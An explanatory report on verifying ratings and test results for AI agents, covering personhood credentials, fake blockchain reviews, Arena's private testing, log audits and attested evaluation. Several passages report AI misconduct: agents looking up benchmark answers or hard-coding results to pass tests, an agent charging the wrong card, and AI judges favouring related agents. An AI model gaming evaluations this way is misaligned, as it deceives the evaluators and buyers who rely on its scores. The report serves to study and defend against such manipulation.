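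4. Her phone also produces a pseudonym for that site. One way is to combine a secret on her phone with the site's name in a formula that is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. The same secret and site always give the same pseudonym, and a different site gives an unrelated one.
5. The site checks the proof and looks up the pseudonym. If it is new, she gets an account and her 20 turns. If she has used up her turns or the site has banned her, she can't start again under another name.

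The issuer knows that a rater has a credential but can't see where she uses it, even if the sites hand over their records. An ordinary digital identity card can't offer this privacy. Estonia's, for example, lets people sign contracts online but isn't designed to hide which cardholder is acting.

Adler and colleagues argue that AI systems can't get around such a scheme because they can't pass for a person offline and can't break modern cryptography. The first reason applies only if the issuer checks applicants offline, such as by meeting them or inspecting a physical document. If the issuer relied on selfies, every later proof would be only as reliable as the selfie check. Privacy is also limited in practice, because a site may still recognize a rater by her internet address or by what she writes.

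The cryptography proves that somebody with access to a valid credential approved the rating, but that person may not be the credential's owner. An owner could lend her phone to a friend or sell access to the credential for $20. Unlinkable pseudonyms make this harder to detect, because a buyer who uses one credential on ten rating sites appears as a different new member on each, for $2 per site. An issuer can lock the credential to a phone or require a fingerprint at each use, but neither stops an owner who cooperates with the buyer. Credentials that expire would at least make the buyer pay again.

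Requiring raters to hold a credential that proves they are different people excludes those who have no documents or suitable phone, or who don't trust the issuer. Their absence can also distort the rating. Suppose a refund agent helps 90% of the customers who have a credential and 60% of those who don't, perhaps because many of them write in a second language. If the second group makes up a tenth of customers, the agent helps 87% overall. A service that accepts ratings only from verified people would report 90% and miss the agent's worse results for everyone else. The service could also accept unverified ratings and publish them separately.

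An issuer can refuse people, cancel their credentials or create false ones. In the earlier example, an issuer that secretly created 157 extra credentials could choose the winner, and the system's privacy would make this hard for the rating site to notice. Issuers, like auditors, can also have conflicts of interest. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also co-founded the company behind World ID, so a service that ranked OpenAI's agents would have good reason to accept other credentials as well.

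Adler and colleagues favour a choice of issuers, partly for this reason. People could then pick one that relies on government documents, biometrics or social connections. But someone might get a credential from each. If a site accepts three issuers and can't tell that three credentials belong to one person, that person can cast 60 votes, and the cheat needs 53 people instead of 157. The number of false votes is still limited, unlike with free email accounts, but a site should allow for the number of issuers it accepts when it sets its cap.

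Ratings that combine several sites have a similar problem. If the refund agent has reviews on five sites, one person can leave a review on each. The pseudonyms that protect her privacy also prevent anyone who adds up the reviews from noticing that they came from one person. The combined score could still be useful, but its publisher shouldn't describe the total number of reviews as a number of people.

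### When a verified person passes on an AI's judgement

A person can pass every check above and still copy the refund agent's reply into a chatbot and submit the chatbot's judgement. Raters who are paid per judgement have a reason to do this, because it is faster.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs, to summarize research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and writing style that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The task was unusually easy to hand to a model and the estimate is now old, so we can't infer from it how many people who rate agents do the same.

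Survey researchers have tried to catch careless respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of such checks. A personhood credential would make it harder to enter thousands of AI respondents in a survey, but it wouldn't stop a real person from letting an AI answer for them.

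Copied judgements also produce the shared errors that a larger crowd can't correct. Suppose a service has 101 human raters, each counted once, and 41 of them ask the same chatbot whether the refund agent completed a task. The chatbot gives the wrong answer because it relies on the agent's confident report, and all 41 copy it. The majority will then be right only if at least 51 of the other 60 raters are right. If each of those 60 is independently right 70% of the time, the chance of that is under 1%.

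Voters who copy a chatbot's opinions can also make AI judges look better than they are. If many of Arena's voters did this, Arena's test of AutoEval against human votes would partly compare one AI system with another.

A service could look for pasted text or an unnatural typing rhythm, but a rater can retype a chatbot's answer from another screen. These checks also don't work on a star rating or a single click, which contains no text. It may be more useful to ask for something that only the customer knows, such as whether the refund reached her bank account, because the shop can check whether a chatbot invented the answer.

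A service that pays its raters can measure the problem directly. It could pick 300 of them at random to judge one conversation each in a supervised room without AI tools, while the rest judge similar conversations at home. If the supervised group approves 80% of the conversations and the group at home approves 90%, the gap is more than four times the standard error of about 2.3 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the gap could come from people being more careful under supervision. Supervising 300 judgements would cost far less than supervising everyone.

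A rating can be honest even if the rater used AI. A customer may use a chatbot to translate the agent's reply or tidy up her own complaint, and banning this would exclude people who find writing difficult. A reasonable rule would let raters use AI to understand the agent's work or express an opinion, but require them to decide the score themselves. The service could ask raters to say when they used AI, then compare those ratings with the rest.

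## How can a service tell that an agent or its maker did not write the reviews?

A rating service also needs evidence about each rater's connection to the agent. Fifty employees of the refund agent's maker could each prove they are a different person, vote once and write their review without a chatbot, but shops would still be reading the maker's opinion of its own agent. Much of what we know about getting this evidence comes from a public registry whose only check is easy to get around.

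### A rule that compares addresses

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard that describes three registries for agents on blockchains, public ledgers that no single company runs. One gives each agent an identity, one collects feedback from its clients, and one is meant to hold independent checks of its work. The identity and feedback registries went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base.

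Clients, which may be people or other agents, rate an agent by sending a number and up to two labels, such as "uptime", from a wallet. A wallet is an account that anyone can open without giving a name. Clients can revoke their feedback later, but the record stays visible.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* represents each agent as a token. Whoever holds the token owns the agent and can authorize operators to manage it. The registry rejects feedback from the owner's address and from any operator's address, but it can't identify who controls any other address. The maker of the refund agent can open a second wallet, send it a few cents and give its own agent top ratings. Owners can also sell the token, and the ratings go with it, so a maker with a bad record could buy an agent with a good one.

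The specification warns that unfiltered averages can be manipulated with fake accounts, and it leaves filtering and scoring to other services. This is a reasonable way to keep a storage system simple, but somebody then has to do the filtering.

### What the June 2026 study found

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and piece of feedback on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Most of the 173,473 registered agents were little more than reserved names. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

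To find coordinated reviewers, the study traced where each wallet got its first money. A new wallet needs a little currency to pay transaction fees, and the blockchain records who sent it. If one wallet first funded two reviewers, the study put both in the same group. It also followed longer chains, so a reviewer funded by another reviewer went into the original funder's group.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
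|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once it is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |

Exchanges probably make the shares of flagged reviewers too high. Many people buy their first cryptocurrency on an exchange, which sends it from a wallet that serves many customers. If 400 unrelated customers of one exchange each reviewed an agent, the method as described would treat them as one group. Xiong and colleagues left out funding from smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but they don't mention exchange wallets, which are usually ordinary accounts. The same problem arises when a platform sets up wallets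 for its users.

A service could ignore funding from known exchanges, but then a maker could fund its fake reviewers by withdrawing from an exchange fifty times. The exchange would know that one customer made all fifty withdrawals, but the blockchain wouldn't show it.

The behaviour of some groups is much harder to explain innocently. On BSC, a single funder financed 20 wallets that wrote 21,863 records, about 74% of all feedback on that blockchain. These wallets gave a score of 70 in 73% of their records and wrote 6,295 records in their busiest 24 hours. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 never made another transaction. The flagging method probably missed this group because it excludes funding from smart contracts, so it can miss suspicious groups as well as flag innocent ones.

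Coordination is also different from self-promotion. The best evidence of promotion comes from Ethereum, where flagged feedback reached 81% of rated agents that had a valid file and a service, but only 9% of those with no file. Among working agents that also had other feedback, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 15.9 points. This is roughly what we would expect if makers were praising their own agents.

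On Base, 98.5% of the rated agents with no registration file received flagged feedback, and few makers would bother to promote an empty entry. On BSC, flagged ratings lowered the typical score by about 9 or 10 points. The study's tables are inconsistent about the exact shifts, with values from 0.2 to 9 points on Base. Some of these reviewers may be programs, possibly even honest monitoring services, that score every agent they can find. Others may be padding the registry for reasons unrelated to any one agent.

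A later count comes from TrustAgent, a company that sells scores for these agents and so has an interest in making the raw data look bad. Its *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* reports 374,082 records on Base by 28 July 2026. Of these, 280,882 (75.1%) were about a single agent, and only 62 addresses had written them, or about 4,530 records each. TrustAgent's figures need some care because it counts 27,615 rated agents, fewer than the 28,592 that Xiong and colleagues had found in May, even though nobody can delete a record.

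TrustAgent also applied its own filter to 150 randomly chosen agents and flagged only 8.8% of their feedback. It attributes the gap from the 92.6% in Xiong and colleagues' study to the study counting records while its own sample counted agents. That can't be the whole explanation, because the study also counted by agent and found flagged feedback on 96.2% of rated agents on Base. The two filters must be flagging different kinds of feedback. I would put more weight on the concentration of feedback in a few wallets, which both sources found, than on any percentage of "fake" reviewers.

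### How many ratings it takes to move a score

The registry's own summary function returns a plain average, and the standard allows almost any number as a rating. Xiong and colleagues show that one rating can then move the average anywhere. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the single rating that moves the average to *t* is

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

If a refund agent has 50 honest ratings averaging 80, one rating of 590 raises its average to 90. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

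Values far outside the normal range also appear for honest reasons. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were labelled as revenue. Some reviewers used the label "review" for a score out of 5 and others for a score out of 100. An average of all these values is meaningless, regardless of who wrote them.

A service can fix part of this by rejecting anything outside 0 to 100. The cheat then needs *k* top ratings, where

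*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*), rounded up

The refund agent needs 50 × 10/10, or 50, top ratings to rise from 80 to 90. At the median cost of $0.0027 for a piece of feedback on Base, they cost about 14 cents. The study's typical agent needed only one top rating to reach 90, because most agents have so few ratings. Attacking a competitor is cheaper still. Eight ratings of zero would pull the same refund agent from 80 to 70, because a zero is further from its score than a top rating is.

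Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or trimmed average and a limit on each reviewer's contribution. Suppose 40 of the agent's honest ratings are 77 and the other 10 are 92, which gives the average of 80. The rules compare like this:

| Rule | What a cheat needs to reach 90 |
|---|---|
| Average, any number allowed | 1 rating of 590 |
| Average, ratings from 0 to 100 | 50 top ratings, all from one wallet |
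| Median, ratings from 0 to 100 | 31 top ratings, all from one wallet |
| Average, one rating per wallet | 50 wallets |
| Average, one rating per funder | 50 wallets with 50 separate funders |

Using the median keeps a single absurd rating from distorting the score, but when the scale has limits, the median can be easier to move than the average. In this example, the cheat only needs enough fake high ratings that, together with the 10 customers who gave 92, they outnumber the 40 who gave 77.

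A cap per wallet works very well against the pattern TrustAgent found, since it would cut one agent's 280,882 records to 62. It does little against someone who opens new wallets, because each costs only a little more in fees. A cap per funder, which TrustAgent uses, forces a cheat to find separate sources of money. But it also makes all the customers of one exchange share a single vote unless the service exempts the exchange, and a cheat can use that exemption too.

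The gains from cheating are still small. On Base, the typical agent that had received any traceable payments had taken in $0.70. That is 259 times the cost of a false rating, as Xiong and colleagues point out, but it gives little reason to build a review farm. If agents start to earn much more through these registries, the attacks so far may not predict later ones.

### Proof of a paid or completed task

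A service could accept ratings only from people who used the agent. ERC-8004 lets a reviewer attach proof of payment, but it doesn't require the proof or check it. On Base, 770 records included a purported proof of payment. Flagged reviewers submitted 92.6% of these, the same share as among records with no evidence.

Most of the proofs seem to refer to real payments. In 669 cases the proof was a payment number that the researchers could look up, and 668 of those payments went to the same escrow account, which holds clients' money until an agent finishes the job. All the agents on that platform share the account, so the payment doesn't show which agent the client hired. At least 600 flagged records therefore cite what looks like a real payment. These records could come from genuine customers whose wallets one platform had funded, or from makers who paid so they could review their own agents.

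A maker can buy its own service cheaply because most of the money comes back. If the refund agent's maker buys its own service 50 times at $10 and the marketplace keeps 5%, the maker spends $500, gets $475 back and has 50 verified purchases for $25. Giving more weight to larger payments doesn't help much, since the maker can pay itself larger sums and lose only the fee. A maker can also produce proof of completed tasks by giving its agent easy jobs and accepting the results.

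Even so, the requirement raises the price from 14 cents to $25 and leaves records. A marketplace that knows its sellers can check whether a buyer's card, bank account or device matches the seller's. This check will miss a maker who reimburses friends, but that scheme needs more people and more trust between them.

Proof of payment can also exclude honest raters. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that the study could trace, and some of the rest may have used a free agent or paid another way. The requirement may also leave out the unhappiest customers, if they give up before paying. Suppose 100 people try an agent, 20 give up before paying, and 72 of the 80 who pay are satisfied. The verified rating is 90%, but the agent satisfied only 72% of the people who tried it. A service could accept proof that the customer started a task and publish ratings of unfinished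 tasks separately.

### Delayed reviews and deposits

When the two sides of a deal rate each other, each may be generous in the hope of getting a good rating back, or keep quiet for fear of a bad one. For example, if the refund agent pays a fraud-checking agent for each job, both can gain by exchanging top ratings. A service can hide both ratings until both sides have submitted or a deadline has passed, as Airbnb does with hosts and guests, so that neither side can respond to the other's rating. This doesn't help if the two agreed on their ratings beforehand or if one owner controls both agents.

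A service could also require each rater to put down a deposit and lose it if the rating turns out to be false. Xiong and colleagues suggest this, and also that changing a score should cost more as more money depends on it. With a $5 deposit, the 50 false ratings in the example would tie up $250. If the service detected one in five, the cheat would lose $50.

It is hard to decide which ratings are false. Nobody can test a customer's claim that the refund agent was rude, and a maker could dispute every bad review to scare off critics. Many honest customers also won't risk a $5 deposit to leave a review. Deposits seem better suited to businesses and agents that rate each other regularly than to a shop's customers.

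### Limiting influence through trust

Fake reviewers can praise one another, but they can't make honest people trust them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) uses this idea in a payment system that limits how much money buyers can lose to dishonest agents, without rating the agents.

Each participant trusts others up to a limit, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust from buyer to seller covers the amount. Suppose two honest shops each trust a dishonest maker for $10. The maker can create any number of fake agents that claim to trust each other, but every payment from an honest shop to the maker or its fake agents still has to pass through one of those two $10 links, so the shops can have at most $20 at risk at any one time.

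The system sets aside trust along the chain while a job is under way, so that two payments can't rely on the same $10. If the buyer is satisfied, the system releases that trust and increases the buyer's direct trust in the seller by the amount paid. Neutral feedback only releases the trust, and negative feedback destroys it.

In simulations with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed at its limit. Under two simpler policies, one that counted positive reviews and one that added up their value, it grew in proportion to the number of fakes. The test mostly illustrates a result that Zhang and colleagues had already proved, since they designed the simpler policies to produce that growth, but it also shows that the software's behavior matches the proof.

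The limit caps losses at any one moment, not total losses. A maker that completes five $20 jobs honestly earns $100 of new trust and can then take $100 and deliver nothing. If the buyer notices only after the feedback deadline, the system treats the silence as neutral and restores the trust, so the maker can do it again. This gap is serious for refund agents, because a shop may not discover a wrong payment for weeks.

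Dishonest buyers can also give honest sellers bad feedback, which destroys trust along the whole chain. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage to a fixed multiple of what the attacker has paid honest agents. But an attacker who pays a seller and then gets a refund keeps the trust earned by paying, so the attack could cost much less than the amount paid.

AgentValve also depends on a starting set of participants assumed to be honest. A new seller can buy a small amount of trust from one of them for a nonrefundable fee. In a network built from real Ethereum transactions, the system found a route for only half of the attempted payments, even with its loosest limits on routes. Nearly all payments went through in larger, denser simulated networks, but no agent market resembles those networks yet.

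Ratings can use the same principle. SumUp, an earlier system that Zhang and colleagues mention, limited votes this way. If honest members' links to a group could carry only 20 votes, 10,000 fake accounts in that group would have at most 20 votes between them. But an honest newcomer whom nobody knows also has little influence, so this approach doesn't suit a service that wants to hear from ordinary customers very well.

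### AI raters with a stake

AI judges tend to prefer their own answers, so a judge can favour an agent even if the agent's maker does nothing to influence it. If a judge also favours agents built on its own model, the effect on a ranking could be large.

If two refund agents are equally good but one is built on model X and the other on model Y, a judge built on X with the full 70% bias that Arena measured would choose the X agent in 85% of comparisons instead of 50%. On a panel of that judge and two neutral ones, the X agent would get about 62% of the votes and, although it is no better, lead by roughly 80 Elo points.

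Adding a judge built on Y restores the balance between these two agents, but an agent built on a third model would still be at a disadvantage against both. It is safer to exclude any judge that shares a model family with either agent in a comparison. The service then has to know which models each agent uses, but makers don't always disclose this, and some agents switch between models during a task.

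An agent that hires other agents can have a conflict of interest when it rates them. The refund agent's maker might also sell the fraud-checking agent, and instruct the refund agent to give the fraud-checking agent top marks after every job. Proof of interaction wouldn't expose these ratings, because they would come with real payments for real work. A service could publish ratings by agents separately from ratings by people, and leave out those where both agents have the same maker.

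The service could also test an AI rater for favouritism. It would give the rater 400 pieces of work with known faults and say that half came from a related agent and half from an unrelated one. If the rater passed 30% of the work labelled as related and 18% of the rest, the gap of 12 percentage points would be nearly three times its standard error, which is good evidence of favouritism. A rater could still behave better in a test than in real use, so the service should mix the planted cases in with ordinary ones.

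### Disclosure and the law

Reviews from people with ties to an agent can be useful, since an employee may know its faults better than any customer. A service can ask every rater whether they work for the maker, invest in it, compete with it or received anything for the review. It can then show the ratings from people with such ties but leave them out of the main score. TrustAgent, for example, states that it is registered as an agent in the registry it scores and that it never writes feedback there. Asking won't stop raters from lying, but those who hide a tie can't say they were never asked about it.

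In the United States, hiding such a tie can be illegal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a rule on consumer reviews in August 2024 that took effect that October. It bans writing, selling or buying reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews generated by AI. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. A company's officers and managers can't review its products without disclosing their connection, and a company can't present a review site it controls as independent if the site covers its products.

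The fines can exceed $50,000 per violation, so fifty fake reviews that cost 14 cents to post could bring fines of $2.5 million. Even if the maker had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $2,500. The FTC has to show that the company knew or should have known what it was doing. Enforcement started slowly. In December 2025, the agency sent warning letters to ten companies, a milder step than suing them.

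The rule should deter an established American company that sells refund agents to shops. It will probably do less to deter the owners of anonymous wallets, because the FTC would first have to identify them, and they may be abroad. It is also unclear whether a number that one agent records about another on a blockchain counts as a consumer review. A site isn't liable under the rule merely for hosting other people's fake reviews, so a rating service that wants to keep them out has to do most of the checking itself.

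## How can a test result reported by an agent's maker be checked?

If shops believe the test results that the refund agent's maker publishes, the maker can mislead them without using fake customers. For example, the maker might state on its website that the agent completes 90% of refund tasks. That number can be accurate and still mislead a shop, so a rater has to find out how the maker got it.

### How an accurate score misleads

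A maker can make its agent look better without reporting a false number:

- It can use a harness that buyers won't have, which can change a score as much as it did for GPT-6 Astra.
- It can run the test several times and publish the best result, which works like unlimited retakes of an exam.
- It can leave out tests. An agent that scores 90%, 80%, 76% and 74% on four refund tests averages 80%, but the maker may mention only the first.
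- It can test a special version, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick. Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons and adding the standard version, according to a statement that Willison quotes.
- It can use tasks that the model saw in training. If an agent passes all 20 of the tasks it has seen and 70 of 80 new ones, it scores 90%, but its success rate on new tasks is 87.5%.

Agents have also scored on benchmarks without doing the tasks, sometimes without their makers knowing.

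### Private tests on Arena

The best-documented case of selective publication comes from Arena's public ranking of models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million comparisons covering 243 models and found that some makers tested unreleased versions under anonymous names and could then publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main ranking before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate vision ranking. Google tested 10. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome.

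Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is usually partly luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so chance could explain the gap. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a maker that can hide the lower score can publish one raised by chance. With margins of about 21 points either way, the best score among 27 identical copies would be about 20 points too high on average.

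A simulation by Singh and colleagues suggested larger gains, but their paper is inconsistent about the size. It gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

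Arena is right that the effect of luck shrinks as votes accumulate. If luck adds 20 points over a model's first 2,000 votes, the error falls to 10 points after 4,000 votes in total and to 2 after 20,000. But the versions may also differ in ways that voters notice. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. More votes won't remove an advantage that comes from choosing the version voters like best. Arena considers this choice good because the ranking helps makers find their best model. It is good for buyers only if they want what voters want, and when Arena later checked the models' facts, it found that popular models were not reliably more accurate.

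Private tests also give makers data to train on. Google's and OpenAI's models received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all visitors' requests. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests graded by an AI judge, so the gain in the live ranking could be quite different, as LMArena replied.

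Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score and to set a public limit on how many private versions a maker can test at once, such as three. Arena instead promised to label some scores "provisional". A score would get the label if the maker had tested more than 10 versions at once, and would keep it until the released model had 2,000 new votes.

Under its April 2026 rules, Arena (2026) now treats the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A maker that wants a score before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. The maker must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

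These rules deal fairly well with luck and special versions. But makers can still test several versions in private and withdraw the ones that do badly, and the rules don't require anyone to publish how many there were.

### Settings, logs and reruns

A rater can ask for five kinds of evidence. From weakest to strongest, they are the test's settings, its full logs, an independent rerun, a test on secret tasks, and a test of the agent that customers receive.

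The settings should include the agent's version, harness and tools, the number of attempts, and every test the maker ran. They let a buyer spot a generous harness, but a maker can leave a bad run off the list. This is harder if somebody else keeps the record. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make forecasts, puts every prediction on a blockchain. A buyer can recalculate the scores, and the maker can't delete its agent's misses. (A maker could still enter several agents and advertise only the best one.)

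Full logs show how the agent got its results. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined 84 passes by five agents on a benchmark of long professional tasks. They reran the grading program on the saved work, traced where each answer came from, compared the agent's final message with the outcome, and repeated each task five times. Only 19 of the 84 passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, 42.2% of 180 passes cleared all four, and inconsistent results across repeated runs were the main reason for failure.

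Some of the other 65 passes on the first benchmark were deserved. Sediqin and colleagues also rejected a pass if they couldn't rerun the task's grading program, or if the agent's results on that task varied too much between attempts. Their method can also be too lenient, because if an agent makes up a number and then runs it through a program, the log looks as if the agent calculated it.

A maker could also edit its logs. Bousetouane's record format guards against this with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the log hasn't changed since the maker recorded it, but not that the log was accurate to begin with, so someone other than the maker has to run the test.

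Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, showed that independent reruns are affordable. They built shared testing software that cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by running tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines. The software also records the cost and every exchange with the model. They ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in web browsing, coding, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. An evaluation cost an average of $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive, where they skipped one model because they expected its evaluation to cost about $20,000.

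Those models are old by now, but the lessons about testing probably still hold. On one web-browsing benchmark, two combinations of model and harness differed by only two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577. More reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Buyers can't see these differences if the maker reports only its favourite combination.

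Kapoor and colleagues also used an AI program to search the logs for shortcuts and mistakes, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases, agents had found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents wrote plausible results into their code to pass the tests. In simulated flight bookings, some agents charged the wrong credit card, which counts the same as any other failure in a simple score.

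Kapoor and colleagues also found testers' mistakes in the logs. One harness for the airline tasks in τ-bench contained examples taken from the test. They discovered this after paying for the runs and threw out the results. On three other benchmarks, agents had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of failed tasks, so some scores may have been too low.

### Secret tasks

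A rater can check whether the model has memorized the answers to a public test by writing new tasks of the same kind, keeping them private and comparing the agent's scores on the two sets. Rerunning the public test won't reveal this. A much lower score on the new tasks suggests that the maker trained or tuned its agent on the public ones, although the new tasks may be harder. Running a few other agents on both sets would help to tell which explanation is right.

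Test tasks don't stay secret for long. If an agent sends its requests to a model on its maker's servers, the maker can record them. For example, makers that host their own models for Arena can collect every request those models get. The safest rule is to treat a task as public once any outside agent has received it.

Secrecy also makes the rater harder to check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on organizations that hide some or all of how they test models. Outsiders could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set because they could read the tasks. A reasonable compromise is to publish each batch of tasks after using it and write new ones for the next test.

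### Attestation in secure hardware

Sometimes the maker won't hand over its model and the tester won't hand over its tasks. A trusted execution environment can help. This is a protected area inside a computer that even the computer's owner can't normally read or alter. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that a given program ran on given inputs and produced a given result. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a version for testing models. For the refund agent, it would work like this:

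1. The hardware loads a public testing program and measures it, which means computing a hash of its code. The maker and the tester check that the hash matches the program they agreed on.
2. The maker sends in the agent and the tester sends in the tasks. Both encrypt their files so that only the protected area can open them.
3. The program runs the agent on the tasks and releases only the overall score.
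4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the agent, the tasks and the testing program.
5. A public log lists the statement. Anyone can check the signature with the hardware company's public key and compare the hashes.

The first versions were slow. The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to save memory. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. Most of the difference came from using a general-purpose processor, which made the work 21.7 times as expensive. The protection itself roughly doubled the cost.

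Graphics chips with built-in protection have removed most of this penalty. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that Nvidia's H100 chips processed 4–8% less text with the protection on. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of 1–3% on the newer B200 in a well-configured system, and 30–40% with standard software settings. Its main test used a model with 229 billion parameters spread over four or eight chips, so size is much less of a limit than it was for the prototype. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and they didn't measure start-up and attestation time.

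Agents are harder to verify than models because they depend on outside services. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used secure hardware to produce a signed statement, called an attestation, proving that an agent's replies had passed through a particular safety filter. Responses took about 25–38% longer, and each attestation added a tenth of a second. The method caught all 210 simulated attempts to tamper with the filter, the attestation or the reply.

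However, Jin and colleagues' agent used a model on another company's servers, and they leave it to users to decide whether to trust such services. If the refund agent's payment tool returns "refund complete", an attestation can show that the agent received that message, but not that any money moved.

Buyers also have to trust the company that makes the hardware or runs the cloud service, and researchers have found ways to attack these protected areas. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from different companies. That makes a forged result less likely, but it gives thieves more places to steal the model or the tasks.

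### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics in place of trusted hardware. The maker first publishes a commitment to its model, a code that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. With each answer, the maker sends a proof that the committed model produced it. According to *zkComposer* (2026), from the chip company AMD, a customer can then confirm that the maker ran the calculation correctly on that model, without learning anything about the parameters. An answer that passes this check can still be false.

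This can work because checking a calculation is often much easier than doing it. Models mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Suppose the maker claims that table *A* times table *B* equals table *C*. The customer can pick a random column of numbers *r* and check whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

For tables with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the usual way of calculating *C* takes 64 billion multiplications, while the check takes 48 million. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. Real proof systems use similar random checks, along with cryptography that hides *A* and *B*.

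Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, and the customer took 2.36 seconds to check the proof. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives a proving time of 150 seconds per token for another system and a model with 8 billion parameters.

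A model normally has to run once for every token it writes, so these times add up. According to *DiFR* (2025), proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days if each token needed its own proof, plus 23 days of preparation. Today's leading models are generally much larger.

*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a method that requires less computation, in which the customer checks only some of the model's internal steps. This takes about 12 milliseconds, but the proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and it reveals the parameters used in those steps. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors, found none that offered zero-knowledge proofs for models, and rated the method as needing further research. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives a slightly more hopeful assessment, describing the newest systems as early-stage infrastructure. For most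 agents, secure hardware is the more realistic choice for now.

Neither method corrects flaws in the test itself. A refund test with only honest claims is too easy even if the hardware signs the result, and a proof that the agent processed a tool's reply correctly doesn't show that the reply was true. A maker could also run an attested test 20 times and publish only one statement. To prevent this, the testing program should add an entry to the public log before each run begins, so that anyone can count the runs.

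### Is the tested agent the one on sale?

A test result is of little use to a shop if the agent it receives differs from the one tested. The simplest safeguard is to record hashes of the tested version and compare them with hashes of the version in use. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that checks the model, the tools and a hash of the standing instructions before an agent runs, and blocks it from starting if anything differs from the approved version. This would catch a changed refund policy or payment tool. But the system exists only as a simulation, and it doesn't check the computer the agent runs on. It also doesn't sign its results, so an outside buyer couldn't rely on them.

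A hash also doesn't help much when the model runs on another company's servers, because the maker may know only the model's name. Kapoor and colleagues found that some suppliers replaced a model without changing its name or telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly tests of 189 model services over more than four months. Each test requested a single token and compared the model's probabilities for it with earlier ones. The results suggested 37 changes across 29 services, though the suppliers didn't confirm them.

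A rater can test the refund agent as a mystery shopper, buying it through an ordinary account without telling the maker and mixing test requests with normal ones. This tests the whole agent, including the model, the harness and any filters the maker has added. It doesn't show why a score has dropped, and the rater needs enough requests to tell a real drop from random variation.

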